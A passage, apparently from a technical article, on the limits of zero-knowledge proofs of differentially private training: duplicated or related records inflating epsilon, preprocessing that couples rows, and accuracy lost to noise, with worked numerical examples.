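The guarantee also weakens when several records contain the same information. Ray and El Jazmi had records for only 10,000 patients and copied them at random to reach 60,000, so the average patient appears six times. If a patient's six copies are in different blocks, each with $\varepsilon = 2$, that patient's data can change the odds of a result by a factor of up to $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. The duplication hardly matters in a speed test, but real datasets contain duplicates too. A proof could show that no two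 committed rows are identical, but it could not easily rule out related rows, such as the records of a married couple with a joint income.

Processing the data before the commitment can make independent records depend on each other. If the lender divides every income by the highest one in the table, each row depends on the highest earner, and clipping the rows one at a time no longer limits that person's influence. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest extending their proof to show that nobody shared information across records before the commitment.

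Finally, a proof can't restore the accuracy lost to noise. For a model with 1,024 weights, a clipping bound of 0.1 and a noise multiplier of 3, the noise in one step has a total length of about 9.6. A batch of 1,024 clipped gradients can add up to at most 102, so the signal can still exceed the noise, but a batch of 32 can add up to at most 3.2, a third of the noise. Larger batches help, but they take longer to prove, and in a small dataset they increase each record's chance of selection and so raise $\varepsilon$. Partly because of this loss of accuracy, *PAC to the Future* (2026) develops zero-knowledge proofs for a different definition, PAC privacy, which limits how well an attacker can reconstruct the data.
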